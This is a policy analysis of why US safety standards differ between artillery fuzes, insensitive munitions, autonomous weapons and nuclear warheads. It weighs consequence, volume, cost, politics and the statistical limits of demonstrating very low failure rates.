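The bill has moved slowly for reasons unrelated to autonomy. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong rules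 on military AI in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Searches in December found no final text.

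## How much of the difference do consequence and volume explain?

The table compares the four sets of rules. The fuze limit comes from *MIL-STD-1316E*, and the current edition keeps it. The warhead limits come from the Department of Energy's Order 452.1G.

| | Conventional fuze | Insensitive munition | Autonomous weapon | Nuclear warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure limited | Arming or detonating too early | Violent reaction to fire, impact or a nearby explosion | Engaging something the commander did not intend | Premature nuclear detonation |
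| Numerical limit | 1 in a million | None | None | 1 in a billion in normal conditions, 1 in a million in an accident |
| Unit | Per fuze, until arming starts | Pass or fail on each test | None | Per warhead lifetime, and per accident |
| Evidence | Fault trees, hazard analysis and tests | Up to six kinds of destructive test, with few samples | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, plus legal review | Design analysis, plus routine tests of stockpile weapons and parts |
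| Reviewer | The service's fuze or munitions board | The service's scoring board | Three senior officials, twice | A joint safety study group and the Department of Energy |
| Exceptions | A senior official can let a program proceed without a certificate | Each service can probably buy munitions that fail | Four exempt categories, and a waiver for urgent need | Exemptions from a deputy administrator, with the nuclear safety authority's agreement |

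### One in a million, twice

The one-in-a-million limit for a fuze covers its whole life up to arming, including any accidents, while the same figure for a warhead applies only if an accident has happened.

If one item in 1,000 ever goes through a serious accident, fuzes could fail in one of every 1,000 such accidents and still meet their limit, provided they never failed at any other time. Warheads may detonate in only one of every million such accidents. The nuclear rule is therefore 1,000 times stricter than the fuze rule in an accident, as it is in normal conditions.

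### Expected deaths at the limit

We can compare fuzes and warheads by multiplying each limit by the number of deaths a failure would cause. We assume that a fuze failure kills ten people and an accidental nuclear detonation kills 100,000. Ten is high for a shell that goes off beside its gun crew and low for a bomb in a ship's magazine. The nuclear figure could be far too high for a remote airfield or far too low for a warhead near a large city.

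- One fuze: 10 deaths × 1 in a million = 0.00001 expected deaths.
- One warhead: 100,000 deaths × 1 in a billion = 0.0001 expected deaths.

The nuclear rule permits ten times as many expected deaths per item as the fuze rule, because the warhead limit is 1,000 times stricter but the assumed accident kills 10,000 times as many people. The two rules would permit equal risk per item if a nuclear detonation killed 10,000 people.

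Accounting for the number of items reverses the result. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated for 2026) estimates that the American military stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, 1,770 of them deployed. The last official count was 3,748, in September 2023. A million is a convenient round number for fuzes, and probably a low one. If the Army met its goal of 100,000 155-millimeter shells a month, those shells alone would need a million fuzes every ten months.

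- A million fuzes: 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 expected deaths.
- The nuclear stockpile: 3,700 × 0.0001 = 0.37 expected deaths.

These figures are the deaths the rules would permit if every item were exactly at its limit, so they don't measure how safe the weapons are. They also leave out nuclear accidents. If each serious accident had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation, it would add 0.1 expected deaths, so four accidents over the life of the stockpile would roughly double the nuclear total. About 96 would raise it to the ten deaths for fuzes.

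The next table changes the assumptions. Anything a row does not mention stays as it was in the first row.

| Assumption | Expected deaths, fuzes | Expected deaths, warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.37 |
| One death per fuze failure | 1 | 0.37 |
| Ten million fuzes | 100 | 0.37 |
| A million deaths per nuclear detonation | 10 | 3.7 |
| Ten serious nuclear accidents | 10 | 1.37 |
| Ten nuclear accidents, and a million deaths per detonation | 10 | 13.7 |

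Kristensen and colleagues think 1,342 retired warheads are awaiting dismantlement. Adding these raises the starting nuclear figure only to 0.50. The fuze total is still higher unless either a nuclear detonation is very deadly and accidents are fairly common, or a typical fuze failure kills hardly anyone. The second condition is plausible, because a fuze that fails in an empty storage bunker may kill nobody.

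### What volume does to the gap

*Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook from TU Delft in the Netherlands, shows the effect of volume with a car that has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand of these cars would kill about one person a century, while ten million would kill about 100 people a year, although each driver's risk would be the same. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about everyday uses of AI, where minor risks may become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale.

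Volume is therefore a reason to be strict about fuzes. If the two departments had aimed for equal expected deaths from the whole fuze stock and the whole nuclear stockpile, the warhead limit would need to be only 37 times stricter than the fuze limit under the starting assumptions. With ten million fuzes, the factor would be about four. Equal expected deaths per item would require a factor of 10,000.

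Consequence alone would justify a gap between the two limits larger than the actual factor of 1,000, but accounting for volume as well reduces the justified gap to well below that. Someone who cares only about total expected deaths would have to say that the warhead limit is about 27 times stricter than necessary, or that the fuze limit is too loose.

### Should one large accident count for more?

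Safety regulators outside the military have long argued about whether an accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Their usual tool is the fatality-frequency curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often an activity might kill N or more people in a single accident, for each value of N. A regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the activity's curve should stay below it.

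The slope of the line shows how much extra weight large accidents get. If an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, the line is neutral, because expected deaths are the same at every point on it. If it must be 100 times less likely, the line reflects an aversion to large accidents. The Dutch line for industrial sites has this steeper slope, because the yearly probability of an accident with n deaths should not exceed 0.001 divided by n squared.

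In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not suit a dam burst or a crush in a stadium. HSE set only this point, which the British column below extends along a neutral line.

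| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year, if extended neutrally | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Other regulators disagree just as widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a finding that the accepted yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. On a graph of probability against deaths, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls on the same line as the limit for Dutch industrial sites.

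The American military has also adopted some aversion to large accidents. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) covers missile and rocket tests. One of its advisory limits is 0.00003 expected public deaths per mission, which is three times the figure for one fuze and about a third of the figure for one warhead. For accidents that could injure or kill many people, the council adds a chart with a line that gives no extra weight to larger accidents and a steeper line that does, which it recommends. A range must stay within the steeper line or comply with federal aviation rules on high-consequence events.

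The actual fuze and warhead limits correspond to an exponent of about 1.4 for aversion to deadlier accidents, where 1 is neutral and 2 is the Dutch slope. In the starting case, a million fuzes at their limit would have about one failure, while the stockpile would have 3.7 chances in a million of a detonation. The nuclear accident is therefore about 270,000 times rarer, and it is 10,000 times deadlier. A neutral rule would make it 10,000 times rarer, and the Dutch slope would make it 100 million times rarer. Ten nuclear accidents would lower the exponent to 1.2, and ten million fuzes would raise it to 1.6.

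So a moderate aversion to large accidents, of a kind regulators apply elsewhere, could explain the whole gap between the fuze and the warhead. But the fit is weak evidence that it does, because some exponent will always fit two points. Order 452.1G states its limits without deriving them.

The absolute level can also be checked, though less reliably. If warheads last 30 years, the stockpile's permitted chance of a detonation in normal conditions is about one in eight million a year. That is close to the extended British limit of one in ten million, but more than a million times looser than the Dutch limit. The comparison applies rules for chemical plants to accidents far larger than those they were written for, but it suggests that the one-in-a-billion figure is not extreme for an accident on this scale.

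### Why equal lives may deserve equal weight

The objection to aversion is that it can increase the total number of deaths. Suppose a safety office can fund only one of two programs. The first prevents 100 accidents with one death each, and the second prevents a single accident with 50 deaths. On the Dutch slope, one accident with 50 deaths weighs as much as 2,500 single deaths, so the office would choose the second program and 50 more people would die. Those people have the same claim to protection as anyone killed in a disaster, even though fewer people notice their deaths.

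Applied to weapons, the objection favors protecting the loader and the ammunition handler. Halving the permitted failure rate of a million fuzes would reduce expected deaths by five in the starting case, while halving the warhead limit would reduce them by less than 0.2.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives mixed guidance on whether the possible size of an accident justifies stricter safety requirements. Employers must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes the view that this judgment should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go." But under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the policy is not to enforce risk reductions when the possible size of the accident is the only concern. HSE expects operators to take the cheaper measures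 voluntarily.

Part of the disagreement goes away if the deaths in the accident are not the only harm. A regulator can value every life equally and still treat a nuclear detonation as worse than 10,000 fuze failures, because the detonation causes other harms that the fuze failures do not.

### Harms that a death count leaves out

One of these is the loss of any chance to learn from accidents. Redington writes that most fuze requirements "have been paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians." That is a terrible way to improve a design, but it has worked because each accident was small enough for the Army to survive, investigate and correct. Nobody wants to discover flaws in a warhead's safety system this way. A nuclear explosion could also contaminate land for a long time, whereas a depot destroyed by a conventional explosion can be rebuilt.

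Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examines the extreme case of irreversible harm. Physicists had considered whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth, and one group put the chance below one in 50 million over ten years, which it called a safe bound. Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths, without giving extra weight to large accidents. Kent argues that, to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, the limit on the probability of such a catastrophe should be about one in a quadrillion (a million billion) a year, and much lower for anyone who counts future generations or is averse to risk.

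An accidental detonation would not end the species by itself, so Kent's figures don't apply here, but it could start a war. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If an accidental detonation had a one-in-100 chance of starting one, that would add a million expected deaths to the 100,000 from the explosion, and the stockpile's total would rise from 0.37 to about 4. If the chance were about one in 40, the stockpile's total would match that of the million fuzes. Someone who thinks the chance of escalation is higher than that can defend the warhead limit on expected deaths alone, counting every life equally.

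That probability is hard to estimate and surely varies. A detonation in a plant in Texas would probably look less like an attack than one over an allied base during a crisis. The warhead limits also do not cover the mistaken launch of a working missile, which is the accident most likely to start a war.

Some people would reject this calculation. HSE believes that society regards certain risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood." A strict reading would rule out nuclear weapons, since no design brings the probability to zero. Governments that keep them have accepted some probability, so its size matters.

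There is little historical evidence that anyone derived the acceptable probability from the consequences. Kent retells a published interview in which Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that the first test should not go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million. That threshold is three times as high as today's limit for a fuze. The physicist Hans Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought Compton had made the figure up.

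### What is left over

The greater consequences of a warhead accident explain why the standard for warheads is stricter than the one for fuzes. They can also explain how much stricter it is, but only if we assume some aversion to large accidents or a fairly high chance that an accidental detonation would lead to war, neither of which is stated in the standards. Without one of these assumptions, the warhead rule is too loose per item and too strict for the stock as a whole. Volume explains none of the extra strictness, because there are far more fuzes than warheads.

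Uncertainty may explain a little more of the difference. Designers at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division say they take a conservative approach to fuzes because a safety failure would be severe and because it is difficult to establish the failure rate with enough confidence. A limit may therefore include a margin for uncertainty, which a calculation of expected deaths would leave out.

Consequence and volume explain the other two columns of the first table much less well. Low stakes could explain why autonomous weapons have no numerical limit only if their errors were rare or mild. The three deaths in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 come to about 0.00007 per coalition flight, seven times the expected deaths that the fuze rule permits over the entire life of a fuze in the starting case. A flight and a fuze are very different units, but the comparison gives little reason to think the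 danger is too small to limit.

Volume will matter more as the weapons get cheaper. If 10,000 armed drones each had a one-in-1,000 lifetime chance of attacking the wrong target and killing two people, the expected toll would be 20 deaths, twice the total for a million fuzes. To match the fuze rule's expected deaths per item, each drone would need a lifetime error rate of no more than one in 200,000. There may be good reasons why the directive sets no such figure, but small numbers of weapons or deaths are not among them.

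A shell's fuze and main charge offer the clearest test of whether consequence and volume explain the difference. The same crew handles both, the Army buys them in equal numbers, and if either one sets off the shell in a crowded magazine, the same people die. Yet the fuze has a failure limit, while the Army can usually buy the shell even if its main charge fails the insensitive-munitions tests.

Units explain some of the difference, because the fuze limit covers a shell's whole life while the tests assume that a fire has already started. If fires reached fewer than one shell in a million, even a charge that always detonated in a fire would cause fewer accidents than the fuze limit allows. But the record suggests that the danger is larger than that. The Navy thought insensitive munitions would have prevented 148 deaths on its carriers, which is the number expected from about 15 million fuzes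 at their limit. Consequence and volume are the same for the fuze and the charge, so something else must explain why they are treated so differently.

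## How much of the difference do cost, military need and politics explain?

Cost explains a good part of why a shell's fuze has a failure limit and its main charge does not. By the Second World War, designers could make fuzes safer cheaply by adding a second lock. The Army had no affordable filling that did well against fire and bullets until it finished testing IMX-101 in 2010.

### What a safeguard costs

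An artillery fuze costs between tens of dollars and a few hundred. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a little below the value the US Department of Transportation uses, and a fuze failure kills ten people, as in the earlier comparison with warheads, then tightening the limit from one in 100,000 to one in a million prevents 0.00009 expected deaths per fuze, which is worth $900. Tightening it tenfold again is worth only $90. An army that weighed money against lives might well stop near one in a million, although nothing in the published standards suggests that anyone made this calculation.

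IMX-101 adds about $50 to the cost of a 155-millimeter shell, so it has to prevent five deaths per million shells to pay for itself. The earlier fillings added $200 or more, so they would have had to prevent at least 20 deaths per million, twice as many as the fuze limit permits. The Camp Doha fire, the only major American munitions mishap that Hayles counted in nearly two decades, killed three people. The case for the $200 filling was weak if only deaths count, but it looks better if the vehicles destroyed in the fire count too.

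Cluster munitions show how a weapon's price affects decisions about its safety. Each one scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill people for years afterward. One remedy is a fuze that destroys the submunition if it does not go off on impact. Human Rights Watch's *Department of Defense Procurement Requests* describes an Army request for $10.1 million over two years to fit these fuzes to 375,000 submunitions in 5,000 artillery shells, or about $2,000 a shell and $27 a submunition. The year before, the Army had asked for $42.2 million for 11,400 shells, or $51 a submunition, and got $17.9 million.

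In the same budget, 1,026 guided rockets cost $124.8 million, or about $122,000 each. Self-destruct devices at those prices would have added $11,000 to $21,000, or 9 to 17 percent, to the version that carried 404 submunitions. The older unguided rocket cost about $6,800, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors. The same devices for its 644 submunitions would have cost $17,000 to $33,000, several times the price of the rocket. The Army considered even simpler changes to its existing rockets, such as a better arming screw, too expensive and did not make them.

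A $27 device prevents about as much harm on a cheap rocket as on an expensive one. But budget officials judge its cost as a share of the weapon's price, which makes safety improvements hardest to justify for cheap weapons.

Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. Refurbished B61-12 bombs cost very roughly $20 million each, based on a program of about $9 billion for some 450 bombs. If an accidental detonation would kill 100,000 people, tightening the lifetime limit on its probability from one in a million to one in a billion prevents about 0.1 expected deaths per warhead. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $1 million, or 5 percent of the price of the bomb. Removing the remaining risk would be worth only another $1,000.

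The safety parts probably cost much less than $1 million. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, calls the system of barriers, strong links and weak links "relatively simple and inexpensive."

The number of weapons doesn't affect these calculations, because a safeguard on ten times as many fuzes costs ten times as much and saves ten times as many lives. Volume made the warhead limit look too strict only when we compared the total deaths each rule permits. A limit 1,000 times stricter for warheads is easier to defend when deciding how much to spend on one more item.

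### Does nuclear safety override cost and need?

Official rules for nuclear weapons have weighed safety against cost and military need, though officials sometimes speak as if safety overrode both. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996), a chapter of an older manual, called for advanced safety technology "consistent with cost and operational feasibility." It also called for maximum safety, but only as far as operational requirements allowed.

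The warheads on American submarine missiles illustrate a trade-off between safety and weight. A warhead's main charge can be a conventional high explosive or an insensitive one. According to the Drell panel, the conventional kind can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. In a plane crash or a fire, the conventional kind will probably detonate and scatter plutonium. But the insensitive kind has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it is heavier and bulkier.

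The W76, the warhead of the Trident I missile, dates from before insensitive explosive was available. Insensitive explosive was available for the W88, the warhead of the larger Trident II, but officials chose conventional explosive in 1983. The Senate Armed Services Committee had strongly recommended insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons in 1978, and the two departments agreed in 1983 to use it unless a weapon's design or mission required conventional explosive.

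They wanted the missile to keep its full range with eight warheads. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to accept one of three losses:

- slightly smaller explosions from each warhead;
- perhaps 10 percent less range, and so fewer targets within reach or less ocean for the submarines to hide in;
- seven warheads instead of eight.

The officials also judged the safety benefit to be minor, because the Navy handles these missiles at isolated sites. The Drell panel was less sure. In a Trident II, the warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant can detonate. If crews dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads from the side, at several points at once. The limit on one-point detonations does not cover that case. Using a propellant that is nearly impossible to detonate would have reduced the missile's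 range by less than 4 percent.

New evidence had also weakened the 1983 judgment. Computers had recently become fast enough to simulate these accidents in three dimensions, and the simulations showed that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. The panel asked for a national review and better data on whether the W88 met modern standards, but it did not tell the Navy to redesign the missile. It also pointed out that the military argument was getting weaker, because a safer Trident II could fly farther than the existing one if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile.

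The government kept conventional explosive in the W88. Redesigning the Minuteman and Trident warheads to use insensitive explosive would probably have taken 10 to 20 nuclear tests, and the United States has not tested since September 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration also kept conventional explosive in the W76 when it refurbished that warhead, a program it finished in 2018. Its refurbishment of the W88, which produced its first warhead in 2021, replaced the aging explosive with new conventional explosive. The 1983 choice of explosive for the W88 was based on military need. By the time of the refurbishment, the difficulty of changing a proven design without testing was reason enough to keep conventional explosive.

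The numerical limits did not prevent any of this because none of them covers the scattering of plutonium. Where a limit applied, the government was slow to enforce it on weapons it already had. The limits date from 1968, but at the start of 1990 only 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system. The panel wrote that the rest did not meet the criteria and were waiting for retirement or modernization. Only 25 percent of the stockpile had insensitive explosive. A 1985 review called it "distressing" that the government identified the technical remedies in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

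The Navy treated its conventional munitions in much the same way, setting strict requirements for new designs and being lenient about old ones. Retiring old weapons eventually solved most of the nuclear problem. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a page by a disarmament group in New Mexico, largely attributed the improvement since the Drell report to the removal of older weapons.

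### The 1 percent rule for cluster munitions

A 2008 rule on conventional weapons looked stricter than the nuclear rules in one respect, because it allowed no waivers. The Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) announced that after 2018, American forces would not use any cluster munition that left more than 1 percent of its submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) describes the requirement as "unwaiverable." Until the deadline, a combatant commander, the senior officer for a region or mission, had to approve the use of less reliable types.

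A dud is often the safe outcome for a fuze, but duds from cluster munitions are dangerous. An M864 artillery shell releases 72 submunitions, so even at a 1 percent dud rate, ten shells would leave about seven duds on average. In 2000 the Army put the rate for these submunitions at 14 percent, or about ten duds per shell, while a later report to Congress gave 3 percent. Some manufacturers of cluster munitions claim rates of 2 to 5 percent, but people who clear battlefields often report 10 to 30 percent, because soft ground, trees and bad landing angles cause duds that don't occur on a test range.

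Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) says the rule required the military to remove all but a tiny fraction of its cluster munitions from the active stockpile by the end of 2018. On November 30, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it with a policy that lets commanders approve the use of the less reliable types in extreme situations. The services can keep those types until they have enough replacements, with no deadline.

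Shanahan gave several reasons in his memorandum. Cluster munitions work well against massed or moving troops and against targets whose exact position is unknown, potential enemies had become more capable, and years of tight budgets had left the replacements underfunded. He and the American commander in the Pacific also cited a possible war with North Korea. Shanahan added that cluster munitions may cause less collateral damage than ordinary shells alone, since commanders would need to fire many more of those. That could be true of the attack itself, but the comparison omits the harm that duds can cause afterward.

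The argument about replacements deserves some suspicion, because the department had nine years' notice and set its own priorities. Still, the rule had some effect while it lasted. The Army decided in December 2008 to stop buying the cluster version of its guided rocket, whose dud rate ran as high as 5 percent, and later bought a different warhead. The 2017 policy also kept a standard for new purchases, which must meet the 1 percent limit or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

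Congress has its own 1 percent rule for exports, included in the appropriations law of December 2009 and in later ones. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* reported the Pentagon's statement that the shells under consideration had dud rates below 2.35 percent, a ceiling still above the export limit. The Biden administration used a section of foreign assistance law that lets a president set such limits aside. It argued that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that allies could not make enough.

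By 2026 the United States was buying cluster munitions again. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* describes a contract of September 30, 2025, worth up to $829.1 million, with an Israeli state-owned company for a new 155-millimeter shell, the XM1208. In December the Army asked which American firms could make 30,000 a year. The US government says the types it acquires fail less than 1 percent of the time, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress it planned to deliver almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

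A rule that allowed no exceptions lasted nine years and never took effect, while the nuclear limits are still in force even though officials tolerated violations for decades. The wording mattered less than whether senior officials would accept the military disadvantage when the time came to comply.

### Accidents and publicity

Four accidents dominate the history of American nuclear weapons safety. In each case some of the later changes had other causes.

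| Accident | What happened | What followed | What already had other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | A B-52 broke up in the air and released two hydrogen bombs; one went through most of its arming steps, and a single switch kept it safe | Little that the public could see; bombers went on flying with live weapons | Work on coded locks, which came from worries about weapons at allied bases |
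| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | A B-52 hit its refueling tanker; the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium | Spain barred flights with nuclear weapons; the Air Force flew fewer of them | Missiles and warning radars were making the flights less useful |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | A B-52 crashed on sea ice; the explosive in all four bombs went off | The flights with live weapons ended; the numerical limits followed in March and April | The flights were already down to about four aircraft a day |
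| Damascus, Arkansas, September 1980 | A dropped tool punctured a Titan II missile, which exploded, killed one airman and threw the warhead out of the silo | More pressure to retire the Titan II, which the government decided to do in 1981 | The missile was old, and the modern electrical safety system had been in service since 1977 |

The flights were part of airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to end it, partly to save $123 million a year. The Air Force's bomber command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on a smaller program. Cost and declining need had therefore nearly ended airborne alert before the Thule crash, which ended it within days. Ending the flights probably did more for safety than any other change. According to the Drell panel,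 no American nuclear weapon scattered plutonium in an accident between the end of the flights and 1990.

The one-in-a-billion limit is harder to attribute. It appears in a letter of March 14, 1968, from Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission. Walske wrote 53 days after the Thule crash, but the crash more likely sped up the limits than inspired them, since weapon designers had been working on one-point safety since the 1950s and 53 days is little time for two agencies to agree on limits from nothing. Public pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because the public was not asking for a number. The letter doesn't include a derivation, and the Drell panel wrote that there was "nothing magic" about one in a million or one in a billion.

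Goldsboro probably came closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule did, yet it led to less change. The U.S. government kept the details of Goldsboro's arming sequence secret for decades, but it could not hide the cleanup crews at Palomares and Thule, which were on allies' territory. Denmark, which governs Greenland's foreign affairs, also had a policy against nuclear weapons on its soil.

The clearest case of publicity changing policy is the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while parked on alert. Experts warned about it from 1974 on, because a fire during an engine start could have scattered its plutonium or possibly set off a nuclear explosion. No such accident happened, and the missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the defense secretary took it off after the concerns became public.

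Deaths among American troops did not always cause the safety changes that followed them, either. U.S. submunitions killed at least 25 American service members in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army had begun investigating its rockets' high dud rate in December 1989 and changing the specifications in 1990, before the fighting. The changes after the deaths were mostly training and a new emphasis on warning commanders about duds. Until 1989 the designers had paid the problem little attention because they expected to fight a defensive war in Europe, in which American soldiers would never have to walk over ground they had just bombarded.

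### Dread and the price of a life

Some dangers attract more attention than their death tolls would suggest. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by how dangerous they were. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely. The other groups knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but gave weight to what Slovic calls dread, which is strongest for dangers that people cannot control, that could kill many at once, and that fall on those who gain little from the activity.

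*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Starr, 1969) estimated that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times higher when they are voluntary. The similar ratio between the fuze and warhead limits is probably a coincidence, even though fuzes mostly endanger soldiers and a warhead would mostly kill bystanders. Starr compared risks per person per hour, while the weapon limits apply to objects. Later work by Slovic and colleagues also suggested that much of the effect came from dread rather than from choice as such.

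Spending on safety varies even more than people's fears. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected American estimates for 587 measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Costs also varied enormously within each field. Tengs and Graham (1996) calculated that spending the same money on the most effective of the measures they examined could have saved about 60,000 more lives a year.

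Nobody has published the figures needed to place munitions on this scale, but a rough guess is possible for the insensitive shell. Filling 1.2 million shells a year with IMX-101 would cost an extra $60 million. If that prevented one death a year, the cost per life saved would be $60 million, far more than a highway agency would pay, though this again leaves out the value of the ships and vehicles that a milder explosion would spare.

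### Is politics a distortion?

On one reading, politics gets in the way of safety. Money and attention go to whatever frightens people, so more people die than necessary, and the loader's family has a right to ask why. Tengs and Graham's estimate of 60,000 lives is the best evidence for this view. The SRAM-A also supports it, because press coverage of it changed between 1989 and 1990 but the danger did not.

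On the other reading, public alarm reflects harms that a death count misses. Palomares killed seven airmen and Thule killed one, tolls like those of ordinary bomber crashes. But both crashes contaminated land and damaged relations with an ally, and the Air Force lost the use of Spain's airspace after Palomares. The Drell panel thought that detonating one warhead's conventional explosive could contaminate about 100 square kilometers and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up. The 1996 manual lists the "political and military importance" of nuclear weapons before their destructive power among the reasons for treating them specially. Officials were deliberately counting political harm, and it is hard to say they were wrong to.

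The second reading seems right about why nuclear weapons have a stricter standard, but it explains less well when and where anyone acts on that standard. If politics responded reliably to hidden harm, the Goldsboro accident would have changed more than the Thule accident did. That was impossible because hardly anyone knew about Goldsboro. Politics also responds much less when some people are harmed than when others are. Civilians made up 87 percent of the recorded cluster-munition casualties in 2025 whose status was known, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), and new casualties occurred in nine countries, none of them the United States. Congress responded to that harm with its export rule, but a president set the rule aside when the shells became useful in a war.

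The alarm over Palomares and Thule also did not produce a numerical standard for scattered plutonium, the harm people saw there. In 1990 the government was still studying whether such a standard was feasible, and the current Department of Energy order has none.

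## Can such low failure rates be demonstrated?

Testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as the fuze and warhead limits. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, about 3/n for large n. The true rate could be higher, but then the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

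| Clean trials | Failure rate they rule out | Where such a number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 78 percent | A shell's repeated bullet or fire test |
| 50 | Above 6 percent | The Navy's qualification batch for a fuze |
| 175,000 | Above 1 in 58,000 | The Navy's Mark Series devices, if each counts as one trial |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million | What the fuze limit would require |
| 3 billion | Above 1 in a billion | What the warhead limit would require |

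At its production goal, the Army would take two and a half years to make three million shells. If one fuze failed, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials instead. The limit for warheads applies to a warhead's whole lifetime. If each warhead lasts 30 years, a stockpile of 3,700 would take about 24 million years to accumulate 3 billion lifetimes. Testing the separate limit for accidents would require 3 million staged crashes and fires.

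### The same problem in software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to about 114 years, and a single failure would still give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

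Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut. As programmers fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a statistical model can extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to about one in 1,300 after the sixth. On that trend the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running.

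Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix removes a rarer one (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. That person would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds on another billion. A tester who has only 1,000 failure-free hours and wants even odds on a million must more or less believe before testing that the program will run that long.

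A good track record doesn't justify that belief either. If a company's first ten systems all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the same reasoning gives the eleventh about a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. Littlewood and Strigini do not think the requirement is excessive, since a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would still leave a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. But they argue that engineers might build a system that meets the requirement and not know that it does until it had been in service for a very long time.

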